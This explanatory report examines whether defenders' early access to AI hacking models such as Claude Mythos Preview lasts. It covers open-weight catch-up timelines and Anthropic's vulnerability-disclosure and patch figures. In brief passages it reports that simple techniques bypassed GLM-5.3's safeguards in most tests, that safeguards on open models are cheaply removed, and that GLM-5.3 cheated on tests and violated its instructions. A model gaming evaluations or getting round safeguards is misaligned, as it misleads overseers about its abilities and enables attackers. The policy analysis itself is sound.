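# Do defensive head starts against dangerous AI capabilities last?

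## What is a defensive head start, and what would it mean for one to last?

A defensive head start is a period in which the people who protect a system can use a capability that attackers do not yet have. On 7 April 2026 the AI company Anthropic tried to create one. It gave about 50 organisations, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, access to its AI model Claude Mythos Preview, but withheld the model from general release. The model was unusually good at finding security flaws in software. Nolan (2026) reported in Fortune that Anthropic was concerned the model could make large AI-driven cyberattacks more likely that year.

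Anthropic's launch announcement, *Project Glasswing* (2026), described the programme as a step towards "a durable advantage" for defenders. By June, in *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), the company expected many other AI companies to have models of the same class within 6 to 12 months, but it hoped that this short lead would produce "a permanent advantage for defenders".

### Where the idea comes from

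The strategy is much older than the model. In *Existential Risks* (2002), the philosopher Nick Bostrom argued that nobody can reliably ban a technology with large commercial potential, but that people can influence how fast different technologies arrive, and perhaps in what order. He proposed holding back the dangerous ones and speeding up the beneficial ones, above all those that reduce the dangers of others. This is now usually called differential technology development. His main example was nanotechnology, where a single release of self-replicating machines could be fatal. The desirable sequence was to deploy defences, not merely invent them, before many independent powers could build the weapons.

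In the same passage, Bostrom regarded advances that help offence and defence equally as neutral for security, unless a responsible country makes them and so increases its lead over potential enemies. This is a difficulty for programmes like Anthropic's, because a model that finds software flaws comes close to such an advance. Engineers who want to repair a flaw and attackers who want to exploit it both need to find it. The model's existence alone doesn't make anyone safer, so any gain in security has to come from who gets it first and what they do before others have it.

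Two decades later, Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues (2022) developed the idea for research funders and regulators in *Differential technology development*. They suggested delaying technologies that raise a risk and advancing those that lower it, whether by defending against the risky technology, making it safer or replacing it. The approach works only if someone can foresee what a technology will do and change its timing, and they found both to be possible some of the time. Sandberg, one of the co-authors, is less hopeful about general-purpose technologies in the chapter *Differential Technology Development*, because their effects are mixed and hard to predict. Mythos Preview is a general-purpose technology. Anthropic attributes its skill at finding flaws to its general skill at writing and reasoning about code, so the company had no separate defensive technology to develop first. It could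 instead control who used the model and when.

That control weakens with time. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, treat an AI model's performance as a function of how much its developer spends on computing power for training. As chips get cheaper and algorithms need fewer operations, a given level of performance costs less to reach. Training an image classifier to 93 percent accuracy on a standard test cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. A given budget also buys higher performance, so the biggest spenders can keep advancing as others reach their previous level. In this model, large developers usually reach a dangerous capability first, and it then spreads to more and more people. Pilz and colleagues call the time in between a critical period for building defences.

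In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025), Toner, an AI policy researcher, named the time between the first demonstration of a dangerous capability and its wide availability the "adaptation buffer". Toner was arguing against trying to keep such capabilities out of the wrong hands indefinitely. Because a fixed level of capability keeps getting cheaper, Toner argued, the authorities would have to monitor ever smaller actors more intrusively and with less success. Toner would rather lengthen the buffer at both ends, by delaying openly available equivalents and forecasting dangerous capabilities earlier, and make full use of it. Toner concedes that the buffer may still be too short, for instance if someone discovers a technique that suddenly makes models already in circulation much better at hacking.

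Differential access is one way of using the buffer, by shaping who can use an AI capability so that defenders gain more from it than attackers. Researchers at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, introduced the term in 2025, and two of them returned to it after Anthropic's launch. In *Beyond Glasswing*, Ee and Kraprayoon (2026) stress that the "differential" is the gap between attackers and defenders, which a developer does not widen simply by drawing up a list of approved users. Hospitals and water utilities also need tools that fit their systems and staff who can run them. Kraprayoon and Mittelsteadt, in *Advancing America’s Cyber Strategy with Differential Access*, likewise treat access as only a starting point. Ee and Kraprayoon acknowledge that buffers also have drawbacks: the public waits longer for useful models, outsiders cannot check the developer's claims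 about those models, and some people have the capability while others do not. Who should have it is a separate dispute.

### The basic terms

A vulnerability, or flaw, is a mistake in software or hardware that an attacker could use. Mythos Preview found a 27-year-old vulnerability in OpenBSD, an operating system with a reputation for security. The flaw let an attacker crash any machine running OpenBSD just by connecting to it. An exploit is a working way of using a vulnerability. IAPS's *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape* (2026) compares an exploit to a crowbar and notes that a sophisticated one can take people days or weeks to make. A patch is a change to software that removes a vulnerability. Hardening is a broader term for any change that makes a system more difficult to attack.

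Writers use "zero-day" in two ways. In the stricter sense, it is a vulnerability that attackers learned about before a fix was available. Anthropic uses the word more loosely, for any flaw previously unknown to the software's developers, and in April it announced thousands of zero-days in this sense. Attackers may never have known about most of them, so the count is a poor guide to how many attacks the discoveries prevented.

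People who find software flaws and want them fixed generally practise coordinated disclosure, which means telling the software's maintainer privately and publishing only after a fix or an agreed deadline. For many flaws still unpatched in April, Anthropic published a cryptographic hash, a string of characters computed from the details. The hash doesn't reveal the details, but it lets anyone check later that Anthropic already had them when it published the hash.

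An open-weight model is one whose parameters, the numbers that training produces, anyone can download, run and modify. A company that keeps a model on its own servers can monitor use and close accounts. Pilz and colleagues point out that it permanently loses this control once it publishes the parameters. Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) add in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* that small teams can often remove a model's safeguards cheaply. The release of an equally capable open-weight model is therefore the clearest public sign that a head start is over. The head start over a state that can train or steal a comparable model may have ended earlier.

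### From a discovery to a protected machine

Finding a flaw protects nobody until several other people have done their part. A head start has to complete five steps:

1. Find the flaw.
2. Fix it. The maintainer has to confirm the report, write a patch and test that it breaks nothing else.
3. Release the fix to those who run the software.
4. Install it on the affected machines.
5. Stay safe afterwards, while attackers' tools improve and the software itself changes.

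AI has so far helped most with the first step. The later work falls largely to maintainers, who often lack money and time, and to thousands of separate operators. Caution is reasonable because a bad patch can do great damage. Ee and Kraprayoon give the example of a faulty 2024 update from the security company CrowdStrike that disrupted airports. Installation is slow for similar reasons. IAPS describes hospitals and public utilities that cannot easily take systems offline, and machines that remain vulnerable for months or years after a patch exists. Patch adoption is the share of affected machines that have the patch installed, and the long tail is the machines still without it long after most others have updated.

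Speeding up the early steps alone can make matters worse. CSET's *Will AI Make Cyber Swords or Shields* (2022), from a research centre at Georgetown University, summarises a modelling study in which both exploits and patches appear instantly. After 100 days, 30 percent more systems remain exposed than under present conditions, because attackers can act at once but systems stay vulnerable until someone updates them. Improving patch adoption fivefold cuts the peak number of exposed vulnerabilities by about 25 percent. These results depend on the model's assumptions about how people install updates.

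### Coverage and endurance

Whether a head start has worked is really two questions, and a programme could do well on one and badly on the other.

Coverage is the share of exposed systems that have protection when attackers get the capability. It shrinks at each step between finding a flaw and installing its patch. Suppose, for illustration, that defenders find 80 percent of the flaws attackers will later be able to find, maintainers release patches for 80 percent of those, and operators install each patch on 80 percent of machines. On an average machine, only about half of the flaws would be fixed (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 ≈ 0.51). If a machine started with two such flaws, and the chances are independent, both would be fixed in only about a quarter of cases, and an attacker needs only one. Coverage also depends on the attacker, since a state may get the capability months before a criminal gang does,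 when fewer patches are installed.

A defensive head start lasts if its protection holds as tools and software change. Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?*, give a theoretical reason to think it might. They treat an attack's expected success as a function of the attacker's and defender's investments, and ask what happens as both grow in a fixed proportion. In their model of the search for undiscovered flaws, growth first favours the attacker, who can exploit flaws in whatever the defender has not yet checked. Beyond some level it favours the defender, who is running out of places to check. They compare this with a border wall, which is much more than twice as good when it covers the whole border as when it covers half, because the attacker can no longer walk round the end.

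In their model, attackers and defenders invest in parallel, so applying it to a head start means extending it slightly. A head start gives defenders a chance to get past the range of investment that favours attackers before attackers can search at the same rate. If defenders are still in that range when their lead ends, more investment by both sides would make things worse for a time.

The argument also assumes that defenders can eventually run out of vulnerabilities to find. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) describes the number of vulnerabilities as finite "for any fixed system", but software in use rarely stays the same. New code introduces new mistakes, and better tools find old mistakes that earlier tools missed. FFmpeg, which much other software uses to handle video, contained a flaw for 16 years in a line of code that automated testing tools had run five million times without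 catching the problem. (The common form of such testing, fuzzing, feeds a program many unusual inputs to see whether it fails.) Defenders who relied on those tests would have had good reason to think the line was sound until Mythos Preview found the flaw.

A single lead is harder to make last than a rolling one. With a single lead, defenders get one capability early. The lead ends when attackers obtain an equivalent, and the hardened systems then have to hold without further help. With a rolling lead, defenders get every new model first, so they can keep searching for vulnerabilities with a better model than attackers have. Anthropic moved toward a rolling lead in October 2026, when it expanded a programme that gives qualifying security professionals its most capable models, including "new models moving forward". Kraprayoon and Mittelsteadt want the US government to negotiate agreements that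 also cover future models.

Toner thinks that using newer models against older ones can work to some extent in some cases. Pilz and colleagues identify conditions under which it would stop working. If models reach a ceiling where more performance no longer makes them more useful, the followers catch up, although the leaders may still be able to run many more copies. A rich state may also train models close to the best. And with every new model, defenders return to the first of the five steps and have new flaws to repair. A rolling lead protects only as long as someone keeps renewing it.

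### What to compare it with

The effect of a head start is the difference between the harm that occurred and the harm that would have occurred without it. Counting attacks before and after will not show this effect, because the capability spreads in the meantime, and attacks may rise even if early repairs prevented a great many of them. A year with few attacks is also weak evidence, since attackers may have been busy elsewhere. Bernardi and colleagues give a useful form of the comparison when they define adaptation as reducing the expected harm from a capability while holding fixed how far that capability spreads. To assess lasting protection, the comparison is with a case in which attackers get the same model on the same day, but defenders have done no early work with it.

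Holding the date fixed matters because a restricted release may postpone attacks by withholding the model and may also prevent some through software repairs. Postponement is valuable, but it ends when the buffer does. Ee and Kraprayoon compare this to China's zero-Covid policy, which suppressed the virus at home for about two years. A devastating wave of deaths followed when the policy ended, because China's vaccines were less potent than the Western mRNA ones and few of the vulnerable elderly had taken them.

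Rediscovery, the independent finding of the same vulnerability by a second party, further complicates the estimate. Repairing a flaw prevents no attack if no attacker would ever have found it. If another defender would have found the flaw a month later with ordinary tools, the head start brought the repair forward by a month. Most of the benefit comes from repairing flaws that attackers would otherwise have found first. Researchers must subtract from that benefit any harm the repairs cause, for instance by drawing attackers' attention to unpatched machines. Because researchers cannot observe what would have happened without the head start, they must rely on indirect comparisons, such as whether later tools still find flaws in code that earlier tools have searched.

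### Why the evidence comes mostly from computer security

Such comparisons are at least possible in computer security. Defenders have had early access to new tools before. Public databases list known vulnerabilities, and a US government catalogue lists those that attackers have exploited. A software patch also costs almost nothing to copy, even if it is hard to install.

Biology differs on most of these points. Toner's measures for biology include broad-spectrum vaccines, stockpiles of protective equipment and screening of orders for synthetic DNA, all of which require factories, laboratories or regulation. Pilz and colleagues warn that biotechnology may greatly favour offence, so that even a very capable protein model might not find a cure for a toxic agent that someone designed with a weaker model. Ee and Kraprayoon expect adaptation buffers to matter in other fields too, with similar dynamics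 but different speeds. They may be right about the sequence of steps, but that gives little reason to apply software's rates to other fields. A head start that worked in software, where anyone can copy the remedy, would be weak evidence that one could work against an engineered pathogen. It would be more worrying if head starts failed even in software, because most other fields have slower and more expensive remedies.

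## How long is it before attackers have similar AI?

By most measurements in 2026, open-weight models, which anyone can download, reached a given level of hacking skill about four to seven months after closed models, which developers keep on their own servers. To measure this delay, called the diffusion lag, researchers test an open-weight model, find the earliest closed model that performed as well, and count the months between the two releases.

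yaroslavvb (2026), in *How far behind is open-source AI?*, points out that this is the gap at one level of capability, not the distance to the best model of the day. In June 2026 GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, scored 51 on a general index of ability, level with a closed model only 3.4 months older. The best closed model already scored 60. The lag also looks backwards, since researchers can measure it only after a capability has spread. Applying it to a new capability, such as that of Mythos Preview, is a forecast.

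### What the tests found

In July 2026, the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) published a detailed study of this lag in computer security, *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* It covers GLM-5.2 and V4-Pro, a model from another Chinese company, DeepSeek. Both attempted 70 short tasks in skills such as cryptography and reverse engineering (working out what a program does without its source code). The easiest tasks suited a technically minded novice and the hardest a specialist with over ten years' experience. With five attempts per task, GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best closed models of four months earlier, Anthropic's Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex. V4-Pro matched Opus 4.5, which was five months older.

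The second test was a simulated company network called The Last Ones. A model starts with access to the network and has to complete 32 steps in sequence across about 20 machines, which AISI estimates would take a human expert 20 hours. Over ten runs, GLM-5.2 got as far on average as Opus 4.5, which is just under seven months older. V4-Pro did worse than Sonnet 4.5, which is seven months older and was not among the best models at hacking even when it was new. AISI treats the network results as weaker evidence because it has few such networks, and because a model that gets stuck may lack either hacking skill or the ability to plan over a long task.

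AISI's overall estimate of the gap was 4 to 7 months, compared with 6 to 10 months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025. The two ranges overlap and rest on a handful of models, so it is plausible but not certain that the gap has narrowed. AISI also names limits that could bias its results in different directions. It did not tune the open models for the tests, so it probably underrates them slightly. But the simulated networks had no active defenders or defensive tools, and models were not penalized for setting off alerts. AISI does not predict whether open models will match the more recent jump in capability by Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5.

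Open models were also cheaper. At advertised prices, a full-length run on the network cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4-Pro. On short tasks that both models in a pair always solved, GLM-5.2 cost $6.12 per task, 40 percent of the $15.17 for Opus 4.6, and V4-Pro cost $0.28, about 2 percent of the $12.50 for Opus 4.5. AISI used other providers for the open models, so its real costs may have differed. An attacker who waits a few months may therefore get similar skill for much less money and be able to afford many more attempts.

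Other groups found similar lags. *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), by the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), also judged the model's hacking skill similar to that of Opus 4.6. A study of how long a task models can complete, summarised by 4o4 AI, found that the earlier GLM-5 was 5.7 months behind. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, from the research organisation Epoch AI, gives the newest estimate and ranks Z.ai's later GLM-5.3 as the top open-weight model. These results are not fully independent, since CAISI and the task-length study both use the public tests Cybench and CVE-Bench. Epoch AI finds that the lag in general ability has averaged four months since January 2026, so hacking skill seems to spread about as fast as other skills or a little more slowly.

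UK AISI and CAISI jointly tested Kimi K3, which the Beijing company Moonshot AI released on 16 July. In their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), Kimi K3 averaged 17 steps on The Last Ones, compared with 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best US models. It completed the whole network in one of ten attempts. The agencies concluded that it could attack small, weakly defended company systems if someone directed it and gave it initial access.

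Kimi K3 did much worse at building exploits. ExploitBench gives a model 41 known flaws in the part of Chrome that runs JavaScript, and scores how far it gets towards a full exploit. Kimi K3 scored 32 percent and GLM-5.2 scored 24 percent. The best models achieved the most serious outcome, running code of the attacker's choice on the target, for 20 of the 41 flaws on average. Kimi K3 achieved it for none. So in July, open models could already carry out a multi-step attack on a poorly defended network, but they were well short of the exploit-building skill that had worried Anthropic in April.

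### Why the measurements disagree

The lag depends heavily on which skill a test measures. In June some commentators described GLM-5.2 as a rival to Mythos. According to eWeek's *Z.ai's GLM-5.2 Tests the Limits of Open-Weight Cybersecurity AI*, the stronger evidence for this came from outside tests, including one by the security company Semgrep. That test covered only one kind of flaw, in which a program fails to check whether a user may see the data they ask for. GLM-5.2 scored 39 percent, ahead of two set-ups of Anthropic's coding tool at 37 and 28 percent. On that test alone, open models had no lag. But on ExploitBench, CAISI scored GLM-5.2 at 21 percent, GPT-5.5 at 41 percent and Mythos Preview at 57 percent. An attacker has to both find a flaw and exploit it, so a narrow lead in finding flaws is weak evidence of how well a model can carry out a whole attack.

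An index reduces this problem by combining many tests. Epoch AI built its index from about fifteen benchmarks, most of which test exploit building. CAISI estimates each task's difficulty and each model's ability together, so it can compare models that took different tests. But an average hides which skills are ahead and which are behind. A score can also be imprecise when it rests on few tests, as with CAISI's figure for Kimi K3, which has an unusually wide margin of error because it comes from ExploitBench alone.

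Tests also become outdated. In *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) argue that every benchmark is a product of its era, so measuring all past models with one fixed set of benchmarks is a mistake. If a test has become easy, for example, old and new models all score near the top, and the lag looks shorter than it is.

Developers' own claims tend to give the shortest lags. Z.ai's description of its model, *GLM-5.3*, calls it state of the art on CyberGym, a test of finding vulnerabilities. If that ranking includes closed models, the lag on CyberGym is zero, though Barry puts the same model 6 to 7 months behind overall. Developers choose which results to feature and set the test conditions. According to noze's *GLM-5.3*, Z.ai adjusted the time limit on another test, ExploitGym, for how fast each model produces text, instead of using clock time. This is a reasonable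 way to compare skill, but a slow model would still hold back a real attacker. *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that Irregular, an outside security company, saw GLM-5.3 succeed at multistage attacks but also violate its instructions in separate tests. A correct answer reached by cheating raises a model's score without showing the skill the test is meant to measure.

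Estimates of the lag are less stable when the best closed models improve suddenly. Z.ai published GLM-5.3's parameters on 25 August. Its lag is 6.6 months if it is as capable as Opus 4.6, from 5 February, but 4.6 months if it is as capable as Mythos Preview, from 7 April. Epoch AI found Mythos Preview to be about 7 months ahead of the previous trend, so there is a wide range of scores between those two models. yaroslavvb's rule matches a model in that range with the next closed model above it, which gives the shorter lag. Matching the same model with the closed model below it would lengthen the lag by up to two months, even though its capabilities would be unchanged.

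A shorter lag may also leave a large difference in skill. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* estimated in February that the length of hacking tasks the best models could reliably complete had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. AISI's estimate the previous November was 8 months. At the faster rate, a lag of 4 to 7 months means the best closed models can handle tasks about 1.8 to 2.8 times as long as open ones can. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded that trend.

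### The Mythos Preview head start, date by date

| Date in 2026 | Event | Days since the start |
|---|---|---|
| 7 April | Anthropic announces Mythos Preview and restricts access to it | 0 |
| 23 April | OpenAI releases GPT-5.5 | 16 |
| 16 June | Z.ai releases GLM-5.2, about level with closed models of February | 70 |
| 16 July | Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3, and publishes its parameters later | 100 |
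| 14 August | Z.ai announces GLM-5.3 but holds back its parameters | 129 |
| 25 August | Z.ai publishes GLM-5.3's parameters | 140 |

Anthropic's partners had the only model of this class for little more than two weeks. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* had described the model as a step up over its predecessors. AISI then found GPT-5.5 roughly equal to it on the institute's hardest short tasks, with success rates of 71.4 percent for GPT-5.5 and 68.6 percent for Mythos Preview, according to Digital Today. A newer version of Mythos Preview did better on long attacks, completing a simulated network called The Last Ones in six of ten attempts, compared with three for GPT-5.5. It was also the first model to complete a second simulated network, Cooling Tower. Anthropic released a successor, Mythos 5, in June, according to Epoch AI.

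GPT-5.5's release gave attackers more limited access than an open-weight release would have. OpenAI kept the model on its own servers, and the public version had safeguards that were absent when CAISI's evaluators tested the model. Defenders outside Anthropic's programme could now use a comparable model for ordinary security work, while attackers had to get past the safeguards and risk losing their accounts.

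That protection weakened with GLM-5.3. Z.ai had planned to hold back the parameters for two weeks while it tested and strengthened the model's safety controls, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026), but it published them three days early. In late September Anthropic concluded that models as capable as Mythos Preview "have now arrived". Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) found in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that GLM-5.3 could build complete exploits on its own. Simple techniques got past its safeguards in 64 to 100 percent of their simulated tests but failed against the safeguarded Claude models they tried.

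Anthropic competes with Z.ai and has an interest in this conclusion, but Lambert (2026) shares it in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, despite thinking that others have exaggerated the danger of open models. Lambert names GLM-5.3 as the model that crossed the Mythos Preview threshold and cites a trial in which Epoch AI used it to produce a working exploit against Firefox.

Barry's index suggests otherwise, since counting back 6 to 7 months from 25 August gives late January to late February, before Mythos Preview existed. Both findings can be true, because the index averages scores over many tasks, whereas Anthropic and Lambert consider whether a model can do a particular kind of work at all. That second question seems more important for defenders, since an attacker with one working exploit doesn't need a model with a high average score. By that test, the head start over people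 who rely on downloadable models lasted 140 days, although by Barry's measure GLM-5.3 had not ended it.

The 20-week gap is consistent with the lag AISI measured, which implied that the first equivalent open model would arrive between early August and early November. By Anthropic's own later judgement, the first open-weight model of this class came less than three months after the company's June forecast of 6 to 12 months. That forecast was about many developers, so it may still prove right, but attackers need only one such model.

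Meanwhile, two closed models, OpenAI's GPT-6 and GPT-6.2 Astra, beat the most difficult simulated network that AISI had built, as Kovacs (2026) reports in *UK's Hardest AI Hacking Test Doesn't Survive Its First Round*. Zorz (2026) explains in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* that this network, Zero Energy, was hardened and had no deliberately planted route for an attacker. The Last Ones did have such a route. Defenders who use the newest closed models may therefore still have better tools than attackers who use GLM-5.3, but this new lead would also be temporary.

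### Other ways the capability spreads

Distillation means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. Researchers at the security company Graphistry suspected that GLM-5.2 was an illegal distillation of GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Opus 4.8, according to Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026). Z.ai, which develops GLM-5.2, did not respond to Axios. Withholding Mythos Preview makes it harder to distill because outsiders cannot query it, a benefit separate from patching. Distillation may also copy some skills badly, and The Decoder suggests distillation as a reason for Kimi K3's poor results on exploits. This may be because a copy learns only from the answers the original gives, and the public versions of US models block much exploit work.

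A developer can also improve a model that has already been released. GLM-5.3 uses the same base model as GLM-5.2, and Z.ai attributes every gain to further training. Ten weeks after GLM-5.2 came out, GLM-5.3 scored more than twice as high on exploitation tests. This was more ordinary than the sudden breakthrough Toner worried about, and it took money and expertise. But GLM-5.2's parameters were public, so others could have attempted the same.

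Adding software to a model can have a similar effect without any training. CBINEWS's *最多半年，多款大模型将达到 Mythos 同等的武器化能力* (2026) reports that the consultancy Booz Allen scored 18 American and Chinese models on finding flaws and carrying out attacks. Claude Mythos scored 80, the next models named scored 49 and 46, and a version of Claude Sonnet scored 13. When Booz Allen connected Sonnet to an attack harness, software that links a model to hacking tools and keeps it on task, it performed about as well as Mythos. Tests that use a simple harness, as AISI's short tasks do, may therefore overstate how long attackers have to wait.

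Lag measurements do not capture theft or resold access. A thief who copies a model's parameters has its full capability that day, outside the developer's control, and has strong reason to keep the theft secret. Someone who buys access through another person's account gets less, because the developer's filters still apply and the developer can close the account. Either could end defenders' head start over a particular attacker months before an open-weight equivalent appears.

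### How officials judged the window

Officials have generally treated defenders' head start as real but short. After testing Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, AISI wrote of "a critical window to build resilience" and advised organisations to invest in basic security immediately. In July it told defenders that they had "a short window to prepare" before the capabilities of the best closed models might become available without the same safeguards. It declined to predict whether the lag would grow or shrink. Booz Allen, a private firm, expected most of the other 17 models in its comparison to match Mythos within six months.

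By December the British advice had become more urgent. *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026), from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), warns that the "unrelenting progress" of the leading models changes the risk calculation for all organisations. The centre urged them to revisit their risk assessments, including any made earlier in the year.

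## How many of the flaws found during a head start get fixed?

Most of the flaws that Anthropic reported in open-source software, much of which volunteers maintain, still had no patch when its head start ended. On 2 November 2026, ten weeks after Z.ai published GLM-5.3's parameters, Anthropic knew of patches for 629 of the 5,087 flaws it had reported, or 12 percent. Companies that used AI to search their own code seem to have fixed flaws much faster, though outsiders can check less of what they did.

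### What the dashboard counts

Anthropic (2026) tracks its open-source findings on a public dashboard. Coopersmith (2026), in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*, quoted the 22 May version, and Anthropic published further figures that day. The May figures for review and confirmation cover only candidates that Mythos Preview had rated high or critical severity.

| Stage | What it counts | 22 May | 2 November |
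|---|---|---|---|
| Candidates | Distinct crashes or suspected flaws, before any human check | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reviewed | Candidates that people have checked | 1,752 | 6,376 |
| Confirmed | Reviewed candidates that proved to be real bugs | 1,587 | 6,009 |
| Reported | Findings sent to maintainers, reviewed or not | 1,596 in 281 projects | 5,087 in 680 projects |
| Patched | Reported flaws for which maintainers have released a fix | 97 | 629 |

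Six outside security firms do most of the reviewing. They reproduce each bug, judge its severity and write a report for the maintainer. By November, 1,862 reports had gone out this way. Anthropic sent another 3,225 without an independent check, in some cases because the maintainers had asked for all the findings. Most reported flaws therefore skipped the two stages listed above reporting in the table, and some will turn out to be false alarms. Anthropic also has many confirmed bugs that it has not had the capacity to report.

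Maintainers had responded to 3,635 of the reports. Even if those covered every patched flaw, maintainers had responded to at least two thirds of the reports about unpatched flaws, so a lack of response explains only a minority of the missing patches.

The patched share of reported flaws doubled from 6 percent in May to 12 percent in November, but the two figures are not fully comparable. According to Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026), many of the company's reports described the same bugs as its other reports. In November it stopped counting these duplicates and some findings it had withdrawn, which shrank the total and so raised the patched share. Most of the duplicates were probably among the unreviewed reports. Anthropic said in October that it had sent nearly 5,000 unreviewed reports, according to Poireault's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*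 (2026), but the November total is only 3,225.

The share also fell for a time. Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, recorded 421 patches on the dashboard in early September. Anthropic's ledger, a public list of individual findings, held about 2,300 active reports at the time, so roughly 18 percent had a patch. Over the next two months, patches grew by half, but reports more than doubled. A burst of new reports lowers the share at first because nobody has had time to fix them.

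Anthropic probably misses some patches, because maintainers sometimes fix a flaw without publishing an advisory, and Anthropic then has to look for the fix itself, using Claude. But not every patch resulted from the head start. In *Observations on Anthropic's Vulnerability Disclosure Ledger*, Garrity identified 18 flaws that maintainers had patched before Anthropic reported them. Garrity also mentions a flaw in OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, for which the security company AISLE provided a fix well before Anthropic's report.

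### The dispute over the results

Garrity works for VulnCheck, a company that sells data on vulnerabilities and has followed the programme since April. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) counts only 217 fixes in the ledger by November, 15 more than in September. KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026), a German analysis, reconciles this number with the dashboard by noting that Anthropic knows of 629 patches, and that 217 of those findings are marked "fixed" in the ledger.

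The dashboard's higher count, 629 patches, is more plausible. Between September and November it rose by 208, while the ledger's rose by 15. VulnCheck's search of public records found 442 CVEs (entries in the standard catalogue of known vulnerabilities) that it attributes to Anthropic, which also suggests that the ledger is incomplete. But even the higher count is under 2 percent of the candidates. That percentage is a poor measure of how often maintainers fix flaws, since nobody has yet reviewed five sixths of the candidates and most have never reached a maintainer.

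VulnCheck also doubts Anthropic's claim that 94.2 percent of reviewed findings are true positives, because so many findings later turned out to be duplicates or Anthropic withdrew them as unsuitable. Anthropic's definition explains much of this, since it counts any real bug as a true positive, even if someone had already reported it or the maintainer will never fix it. The rate also covers only the 17 percent of candidates that the firms have reviewed, and Anthropic sends them the most serious-looking ones first. The rate is good evidence that Claude rarely invents a bug in the cases people have checked, but much weaker evidence about how many of the 37,966 candidates are new flaws worth fixing. The maintainer of curl, a tool for transferring data, judged that 19 of 34 reports from Anthropic were not vulnerabilities.

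Claude also overrates severity. Among findings that both Claude and the maintainer had rated by September, Claude rated 91.5 percent as high or critical, while maintainers rated 51.3 percent that way. This matters because a volunteer with a long queue uses the rating to decide what to read first.

Two of VulnCheck's other arguments are weaker. It treats the jump in duplicates, from 2 to over 1,600 in two months, as a sign that other people are finding the same flaws while Anthropic's reports wait, but a "duplicate" in the ledger is a finding that matched another of Anthropic's own. Flaws that someone else already knew about are among the 419 withdrawn findings. VulnCheck also points out that attackers have exploited only 2 of the 442 CVEs. The flaws may never have been very useful to attackers, but the number would also be low if the programme got flaws fixed before attackers found them.

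In June, the security writer Bruce Schneier (2026) complained in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update* that almost none of the flaws had patches and that Anthropic was asking the public to trust it without details. Anthropic answers that publishing a flaw before users have the fix would put them at risk. It follows a convention of waiting 90 days after a report, or about 45 days after a patch if that comes sooner. For flaws reported from January 2027, Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* shortens the wait after a report to 30 days for high and critical flaws and 45 days for the rest, and the wait after a patch to 30 days. The hashes in the ledger will eventually let outsiders check the details, but the ledger has only 7,349 entries, about a fifth of the number of candidates.

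This justifies withholding details of individual flaws, but not the total number fixed, which would not help an attacker. Anthropic's updates in May and June gave a total for the flaws its partners had found but not for those they had fixed. Confidentiality may be part of the reason. Quartz (2026) reports that partners originally had to keep findings inside the programme, and an Anthropic spokeswoman quoted in Tech Brew's *The Mythos black box opens* said the partners had asked for the confidentiality agreements. Anthropic loosened the rules in May, so partners can now publish their results.

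### Too few people to check and repair

AI finds candidate flaws faster than people can review them. Between 8 October and 2 November, the number of candidates rose from just over 29,000 to 37,966, while the number reviewed rose only from about 6,000 to 6,376. Anthropic wrote in *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) that it was "bottlenecked on our human capacity to validate these findings". In June, Garrity estimated that reporting the whole backlog would take about 2.4 years at the pace of the programme's first 60 days. At the average pace between May and November, the remaining candidates would take more than four years. Many of them would be rejected on review, so the true backlog is smaller, but it has been growing.

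Adding reviewers would move part of the queue to the maintainers, who are also short of time. By May, several maintainers had told Anthropic they were severely overstretched, and some had asked it to slow down its reports so they could design patches. Anthropic said at the time that high- and critical-severity bugs took two weeks to patch on average, but maintainers had patched only 75 of the 530 it had reported. Some of those reports were very recent, but the average also presumably covers only patched bugs. If so, it leaves out the slowest cases and makes patching look faster than it is.

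In *The next circle of security hell*, Górny (2026), who packages software for the Linux distribution Gentoo, describes the work of handling vulnerability reports. Besides fixing the flaw, someone has to decide how important each report is, which depends on how people use the software. Rejecting a report also takes work, because the maintainer has to explain why. If a flaw already has a CVE with an absurdly high score, automatic scanners will flag it and users will complain until someone changes the code. Górny also worries that the rush to patch everything may be making some software worse.

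Poor reports are only part of the problem. In *Anthropic offers free AI security scans to open-source maintainers*, Pogorelec (2026) quotes Anton Arapov of the OpenSSL Corporation, who considers Anthropic's reports, including its models' raw output, as good as those from people and sometimes better. Arapov finds them especially useful when they come with a working exploit, because an engineer can then verify the flaw at once. The article is about OSS Scanner, a service Anthropic launched in October that sends AI-generated reports, without human review, to projects that sign up. In an early trial, professional testers examined 97 of its high- and critical-severity findings. They judged 85 suitable for disclosure, found 11 to be real but duplicates, and rejected one as invalid.

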